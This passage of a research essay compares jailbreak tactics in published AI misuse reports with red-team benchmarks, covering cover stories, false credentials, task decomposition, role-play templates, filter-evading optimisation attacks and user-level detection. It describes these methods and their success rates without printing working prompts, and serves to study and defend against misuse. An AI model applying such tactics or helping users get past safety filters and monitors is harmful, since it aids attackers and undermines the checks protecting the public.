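This was a systematic search, but Anthropic does not say whether a program wrote the requests or revised them in response to Claude's answers. The laboratory wanted to copy Claude's abilities rather than obtain dangerous information, so this is a jailbreak only in a broad sense.

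The hacking campaigns used a great deal of automation, but for hacking rather than for finding prompts that a model would accept. GTG-1002's software made thousands of requests to automate break-ins, but for the jailbreak, its operators relied on a story that a person could have typed. Hindustan Times lists several frameworks, such as PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI, that likewise automate hacking by coordinating AI agents to scan targets and exploit weaknesses.

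Attackers have practical reasons to prefer a cover story to an optimised suffix. Claiming a false job takes little effort, and the attacker who used Gemini kept using the same story for weeks.

### The tactics compared

A dash in the table means that the published account does not describe the tactic. The user may still have tried it.

| Case | Role for the model | False credential | Emotional appeal | Split tasks | Automated search | Other tactics |
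|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage (GTG-1002) | – | Security-firm employee | – | Yes | – | – |
| Attacker using Gemini | – | Competition player | – | – | – | – |
| Trim's tutorial | – | Security auditor | – | – | – | Escalation, softer wording |
| Iranian spyware (GTG-30006) | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Yemeni missiles (GTG-87001) | – | – | – | Yes | – | Hidden purpose |
| Chinese anti-torpedo weapon (GTG-17001) | Hostile reviewer of drafts | US defence manufacturer | – | Yes | – | – |
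| Malaysian elections (GTG-84005) | – | – | – | – | – | Softer wording |
| Central African propaganda (GTG-04001) | – | – | – | – | – | Neutral labels, new framing |
| Chinese police and state security (GTG-14021) | Intelligence analyst | – | – | – | – | Further prompting after a refusal |
| Chinese opinion monitoring (GTG-14022) | Government analyst | – | – | – | – | – |
| Recruitment in Syria (GTG-14010) | Arabic-speaking expert | – | – | – | – | – |
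| Dating apps (GTG-15001) | Invented dating profiles | – | – | – | – | – |
| Extraction of Claude's reasoning | – | – | – | – | Possibly | Thousands of different techniques |
| Russian espionage, ShinyHunters and hacktivist cases | – | – | – | – | – | None described |

Except for the extraction of Claude's reasoning, no row lists more than three tactics, whereas Jiang and colleagues counted about six per prompt in ordinary chat logs. This doesn't show that criminals combine fewer tactics, because Jiang and colleagues worked from the full text of each prompt, while threat reports include only what their writers thought important.

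The emotional-appeal column is empty because no account describes a user who tried to get the model's help with an emotional story, such as one about a sick child or a lost job. In these cases, users emotionally manipulated other people. The dating apps' operators exploited their customers' hopes of a relationship, and the operation in Syria looked for recruits who were under financial stress or separated from their families.

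One likely reason is that a plea from a desperate parent does not explain why someone needs to map a company's network, while a job in security does. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. Much of that misuse consists of technical instructions to an agent, which leave little room for a personal story.

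In the published evidence, emotional appeals appear mainly in hobbyist jailbreaks, such as the grandmother story, and in red-teaming and experiments, such as the Sapienza challenge, rather than in organised hacking, propaganda, surveillance or weapons work. The pattern may differ for people who act alone and want help with harassment, drugs or violence, because these threat reports hardly cover them.

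### How companies found the cases

Companies often found these operations through sustained activity, outside tips or published articles rather than the wording of a prompt. Sustained activity exposed GTG-1002. The research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the propagandist in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted the company to a Kenyan user who was producing fake grassroots posts. In another propaganda case, Anthropic noticed that supposedly independent news sites had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

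Refusals and blocks can also start an investigation. Anthropic discovered the virologists' platform after a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. Investigations that start this way are more likely to catch users who reveal something suspicious. A user whose false story worked the first time, and who then asked for little, might never attract attention.

In a hypothetical example, 100 attackers state their aims openly and another 100 falsely claim a believable job. If the company catches 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, only one in seven detected attackers will have lied about their job, although half of all attackers did.

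Publication adds a second filter, which may work in the opposite direction. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. A company choosing cases on that basis may prefer an elaborate deception to a plain request that worked. The two filters could partly cancel out, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

The larger set of 832 accounts does not solve this problem. Guru and colleagues selected them from a larger number of accounts that Anthropic had banned, choosing those with enough detail to classify the attacker's methods. They recorded what the attackers did to computers and networks, but their published figures do not count the tactics used to persuade Claude. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better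 detection may have contributed.

The companies' interests may also affect what they publish. Threat reports show that a company is policing its service, and Anthropic uses some of its cases to argue for identity checks and restricted access. In two cases, it accuses competitors of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude. The accounts may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot check most of the conversations behind them.

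Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini traffic and on break-in investigations by Mandiant, Google's security firm, so it covers somewhat more than a report based only on a company's own model traffic. Investigators may find AI-written code on a victim's computer, but the conversation that produced it is usually stored elsewhere.

The largest gap concerns open-weight models. A consultant in Mali (GTG-50027) used Claude to design a national surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban on the account stopped the design work, but the system kept running. According to ynet, the Chinese espionage group UNC6508 installs open models in its victims' cloud accounts, so the victims pay for the computing and no AI company sees the prompts.

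## Where red-team tests and observed misuse differ

In published misuse cases, attackers split work across sessions, told cover stories and reworded requests that a model had refused. Many tests instead send a model a single message with no earlier conversation and score the reply. Tests have to simplify, but some simplifications leave out behaviour that companies later report, and others make an attack look more useful to a criminal than it would be.

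### Simpler prompts in safety training

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 count the tactics in 500 prompts from each of three public safety-training sets. The averages were 1.77 per prompt in HH-RLHF, 1.82 in Safety Llamas and 2.07 in Safe-RLHF, compared with 6.26 in the jailbreaks from chat logs. They concluded that public training data contained too few adversarial examples.

Selection explains part of this gap. The prompts from the logs had all succeeded against a small model, while the researchers describe no such filter for the training data. The training data probably includes many plain requests on purpose, because a model has to learn to refuse those too. A minority of its prompts could also be elaborate even though the average is near two.

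To supply the missing examples, the researchers used language models to generate WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. It has four parts:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones
- 82,728 harmful requests rewritten by WildTeaming with two to seven tactics from the logs
- 78,706 harmless requests rewritten in the same elaborate style

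They then trained versions of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples with the refusals removed, adding different safety data to each version. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | WildTeaming composites that succeeded | DAN-type templates that succeeded | Harmless elaborate prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
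| Older public data | 66.0 | 67.7 | 27.3 | 0.4 |
| WildJailbreak, plain prompts only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| WildJailbreak, all four parts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

Training the model on plain requests did little to protect it against composites. Plain requests almost never worked afterward, but WildTeaming's composites still worked 57.5% of the time. Training on all four parts of the safety data made both rates low, and the model did about as well on tests of general ability as the version trained without safety data.

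The harmless examples were needed to prevent excessive refusals. A model trained only on the harmful examples refused 136 of 250 harmless prompts written in an elaborate style, while the model trained on all four parts refused 4. XSTest, a standard check for excessive refusals that includes plain harmless requests, would have missed most of this difference, since the first model refused 10.0% and the second 8.8%.

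The 1.7% in the table probably understates how often real users' attacks would succeed, because the same program generated the training and test composites from the same set of tactics. DAN-type templates, which people wrote, still succeeded 14.0% of the time. Training on the older public data worked fairly well against these templates, perhaps because the researchers had included some DAN material in it.

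These results come from one small model from 2023, and the tactic counts cover only public data. Leading developers kept their own safety-training data private, so nobody outside could count the tactics in it. Some have since described more elaborate material, such as the GPT-Red attacks that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6 Sol. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 jailbreaks that Anthropic used for testing. Most came from experienced red-teamers, either through a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws or from government institutes, and some combine several strategies. The average of about two tactics per prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how developers train current commercial models.

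### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

A test that scores single requests can miss an attacker whose requests each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He may simply have wanted the information and not been trying to avoid a refusal, but a filter that read each question separately would have had the same difficulty recognizing the danger.

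To measure deliberate splitting, or decomposition, the researchers imagined an attacker with two models. One is weak but has no safeguards, and the other is strong but refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a harmful question into harmless-looking parts, the strong model answers each part separately, and the weak model uses those replies to answer the original question. The researchers define the attacker's gain, which they call misuse uplift, as

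uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone.

This measure needs questions that are too hard for the weak model and that the strong model refuses to answer. Brown and colleagues started from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of its questions. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the questions to be more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the ones that Claude refused, that several strong models answered the same way, and that two weaker models usually got wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

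Each attack could call the strong model up to 12 times per question. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly. The jailbreak column shows the best result from four methods, including PAIR and the multi-message attack Crescendo. The last column shows results for an improved form of decomposition, in which the researchers trained the weak model to split harmless questions well.

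| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Decomposition made the largest difference on GPT-5, which had best resisted the four jailbreaks. A developer who tested it only with those jailbreaks would have seriously underestimated how much help it could give. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly, ordinary jailbreaks worked better than decomposition.

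The attacker gains less than the difference between 1.3% and 50.6%. GPT-5 scored almost nothing when asked directly because it refused, whereas someone guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time. By the researchers' definition, the uplift is about 25 points, since the weak model did little better than guess. The set also has only 50 questions, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of questions alone. The researchers also took agreement between models as a sign that an answer was correct, so a mistake the models shared would count as a success.

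Splitting a task didn't completely hide it from the models, since GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%. When a strong model was willing to answer the whole question, splitting it lowered accuracy, so the benefit seems to come from avoiding refusals rather than from making the problem easier.

### Tracking a user over time

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a filter could detect the attacks. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher danger score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Llama Guard 3, a small filter model, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

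They then judged users instead of single prompts. The simplest method is to read a user's most recent messages together, but an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless messages that the suspicious ones are no longer included. The researchers instead kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from a user's whole history and asked a model whether they formed a pattern. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge needs to be capable enough to recognize a pattern across prompts.

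Even an AUC of 0.86 could mean many false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 users are attackers, and a detector catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would flag 5,075 people, and only about one in 63 would be an attacker. A company could use such flags to choose accounts for closer review, but not to ban people automatically. Brown and colleagues found that attackers could raise the false-alarm rate considerably by mixing in extra harmless messages.

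The test may be harder than the real task in one respect. Its harmless prompts were pieces of WMDP questions, which also concern hazardous biology, while most people ask chatbots about other things. A detector might easily tell an attacker from someone planning a holiday, but it would have more trouble with a working virologist, whose questions may look much like the test's harmless prompts.

In other respects, the test is easier than real detection. It assumes that a company can link all of an attacker's messages to one person. Some attackers in the documented cases used several accounts, stolen keys or models from different companies, and no single company would have seen their whole history.

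Tests of long conversations cover part of this gap. The tactics that Li and colleagues recorded in their study of human red-teamers include sending a series of messages that look harmless individually but add up to a harmful request. But the whole series is in one conversation, where the model and any filter can read it.

### The missing category in the MLCommons test

A benchmark can also leave out a whole kind of attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They used 264 harmful requests, 24 from each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. They sent each request as written, then rewrote it with known jailbreaks and sent it again. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

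Role-play and templates had the highest success rate, 35.7%. Wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format, were next at 32.8%. Attacks that encoded the request, altered its surface wording or ordered the model to ignore its rules succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Maple and colleagues suggest that supplying a legitimate-looking frame or format works better than disguising the text. They add that some models may have failed to read the encoded requests.

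The researchers also ran an attack from the "Content Framing & Deception" category, but left it out of the results because their automated judge could not assess it properly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection that compares classification schemes, matches this category to fictional and hypothetical settings, requests embedded in another task, requests disguised as documents, and appeals to an earlier commitment. Cover stories such as posing as a security tester probably belong here too. The benchmark therefore has no result for the category closest to the false credentials in the documented misuse cases.

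A working judge would have filled only part of the gap, because the one attack the researchers excluded used a single form of deceptive framing. They also tested only single messages to models without tools, while many of the hackers in the threat reports used agents that could run commands.

The benchmark also can't show the effect of combining tactics. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to one category by its dominant mechanism, so a role-play that also includes a false credential and a fixed answer format would count only as role-play. Part of the 35.7% could be due to other tactics in the same prompts. MLCommons (2026) developed the scheme for organisations that must defend their results to auditors, and a single label makes attacks easier to count and compare. *JailBound* (2026), another test of jailbreaks, has a separate category for attacks that combine tactics. This identifies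 composites, but readers would still need a full list of each prompt's tactics to learn which combinations worked. FAR.AI, which advises testing composites, avoided this problem by recording every primitive in each attack.

The judge's errors also make the percentages uncertain. On a set of human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with them would report at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe even for a perfectly safe model, and the overall figure was 18.65%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark, perhaps because more of them were clear refusals, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results. If the judge was less accurate on stories than on encoded text, its errors could also have affected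 the ranking of the attacks.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. Among the three smaller models, unsafe responses rose by about 21 points. Three of the five larger ones, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They may have recognised and refused the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or given answers that were misjudged. Recognising jailbreaks would be good for safety, but a model that refuses anything resembling one might also refuse harmless role-play, as the model trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts did.

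Maple and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and plan a better judge, more human labels and wider coverage for the next version. They keep the exact prompts private so that developers can't train models to pass the test, though this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### What builders test and what users try

People who test their own systems may not anticipate what users will do. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) could compare testing with use because, unusually, they had records of both. They ran an online course in which 87 university educators built 214 chatbots, for example to tutor students or answer questions about a syllabus. The records contain 17,407 messages from February 2025 to July 2026. Only 36 of the chatbots reached end users, who held 902 conversations with them.

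The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each message as desired use, adversarial use or something else, and checked a sample by hand. For every chatbot, they listed the kinds of use that appeared after release and checked whether each also appeared in the builder's own conversations. Builders had already covered 91% of the desired kinds of use but only 6 of the 23 adversarial kinds (26%).

The 26% is a rough figure, with a 95% Wilson interval of 13% to 46%, and the 23 cases are not independent because they come from only 14 chatbots. A few test conversations are also more likely to miss rare behaviour, whatever its purpose, and adversarial use may have been rarer. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 26% and 91%.

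Giving students the answer made up 38% of the failures in end users' conversations but only 4% of those in builders' conversations. In 92% of these cases, the builder had told the chatbot not to give direct answers. End users tried to get answers from eight chatbots, but the builders had tested only two of them for this.

Chatbots whose builders held more test conversations did not have lower failure rates after release (a correlation of 0.05 across 36 chatbots). This sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from more testing, but Xiao and colleagues suggest that the builders were testing the wrong things.

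The 26% figure shouldn't be applied to AI companies. The typical educator in the course held three test conversations, while a large developer employs professional red-teamers to attack the model. Most of the adversarial uses were also mild by comparison. They included asking for answers, getting the chatbot to write an assignment, avoiding detection of AI-written work, and some attempted jailbreaks. Many broke an educator's instructions without involving the underlying model's safety training.

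The results probably apply better to small organisations that build a chatbot on another company's model. A shop or a clinic may also write a few rules, try some ordinary questions and release the result. Professionals could make the same mistake, since anyone who designs a test from imagination can overlook something that users find obvious. Xiao and colleagues recommend basing adversarial tests on what earlier users tried. WildTeaming does something similar on a much larger scale, using tactics from chat logs.

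### Whether a jailbroken answer is useful

A test can also overstate the danger. An answer that looks harmful may be no better than what the attacker could find elsewhere, or it may be wrong, like the useless passwords that Claude gave the espionage group GTG-1002.

Brown and colleagues found that most of the models they tried, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime requests in HarmBench, a standard test, when given a simple jailbreak template. If a free, weak model can already complete a task, jailbreaking a stronger model to do it gives the attacker little extra help.

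Harmful answers are hard to grade without expert knowledge, so researchers often measure quality on tasks with known answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) made models refuse maths problems, used jailbreaks to get around the refusals and checked whether the answers were right. On the hardest problems, PAIR reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by more than 80%, and TAP reduced it by more than 40%. PAIR rewrites the request, so it may have changed some of the problems or obscured details needed to solve them. A judge that checked only for refusals would have counted many of these wrong answers as successes.

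Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose much less. They applied their 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions from five tests, mostly in biology, and measured

relative loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and part of Haiku's loss came from failing to decode them. Jailbreaks based on role-play or injected instructions reduced the stronger models' accuracy by only a few per cent, so an attacker who writes in ordinary language could probably still use most of a strong model's ability.

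The number of tokens a jailbreak added correlated with the loss (0.69). This suggests an elaborate combination of tactics may reduce the quality of the answer even when the jailbreak succeeds. However, length isn't the same as the number of tactics, and the researchers didn't add tactics one at a time to measure the effect of each.

Jailbreaks also reduced performance more on tasks that required more reasoning. The average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 12.0% on the biology part of WMDP, which mainly tests recall. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help with any request. If this result holds up, the loss could matter a great deal for hacking that relies on agents.

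The science questions are only a stand-in for harmful requests, and Claude would normally answer many of them anyway, as Brown and colleagues found with WMDP. The experiment shows how much a jailbreak's disguise worsens the model's answers, but not whether the model would answer equally well when asked for something it was trained to refuse. Answering a multiple-choice biology question correctly is also much easier than carrying out a laboratory procedure. Still, Zhu and colleagues make a reasonable case that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make their best models' answers worse.

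### The case for automated tests

Many of these gaps come from testing too little or testing the wrong thing, and automated tests can help with both. They cost far less than human red-teaming, can cover combinations that a busy tester would skip, and aren't based on the assumption that users will cooperate.

A developer can repeat an automated test after every change to a model. Maple and colleagues used the same requests and judge with and without jailbreaks, which makes the attacks' effect easier to see. Such comparisons are reliable only if the rest of the test stays fixed. Jailbreaks raised unsafe responses by an average of 19.8 points in the consortium's earlier benchmark and 7.57 in the new one, but the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed, so the drop doesn't show that models became safer.

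Automated tests can also cover misuse that single-message benchmarks miss. Brown and colleagues tested split tasks on seven models without human attackers, and used the same material to compare defences. Threat reports are more realistic, but they cover only attackers who were caught.

A program may find a weakness before criminals do. Zhu and colleagues tested an optimisation attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking on three Claude models protected by Anthropic's filters. On 25 harmful biology requests, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past the filter, and the attack reduced accuracy on the science tests by less than 5%. Getting past the filter doesn't prove that the model gave a useful answer, because a refusal would pass too. But none of the documented misuse cases involves an attack of this kind, so a company that tested only criminals' known tactics would have missed the weakness.
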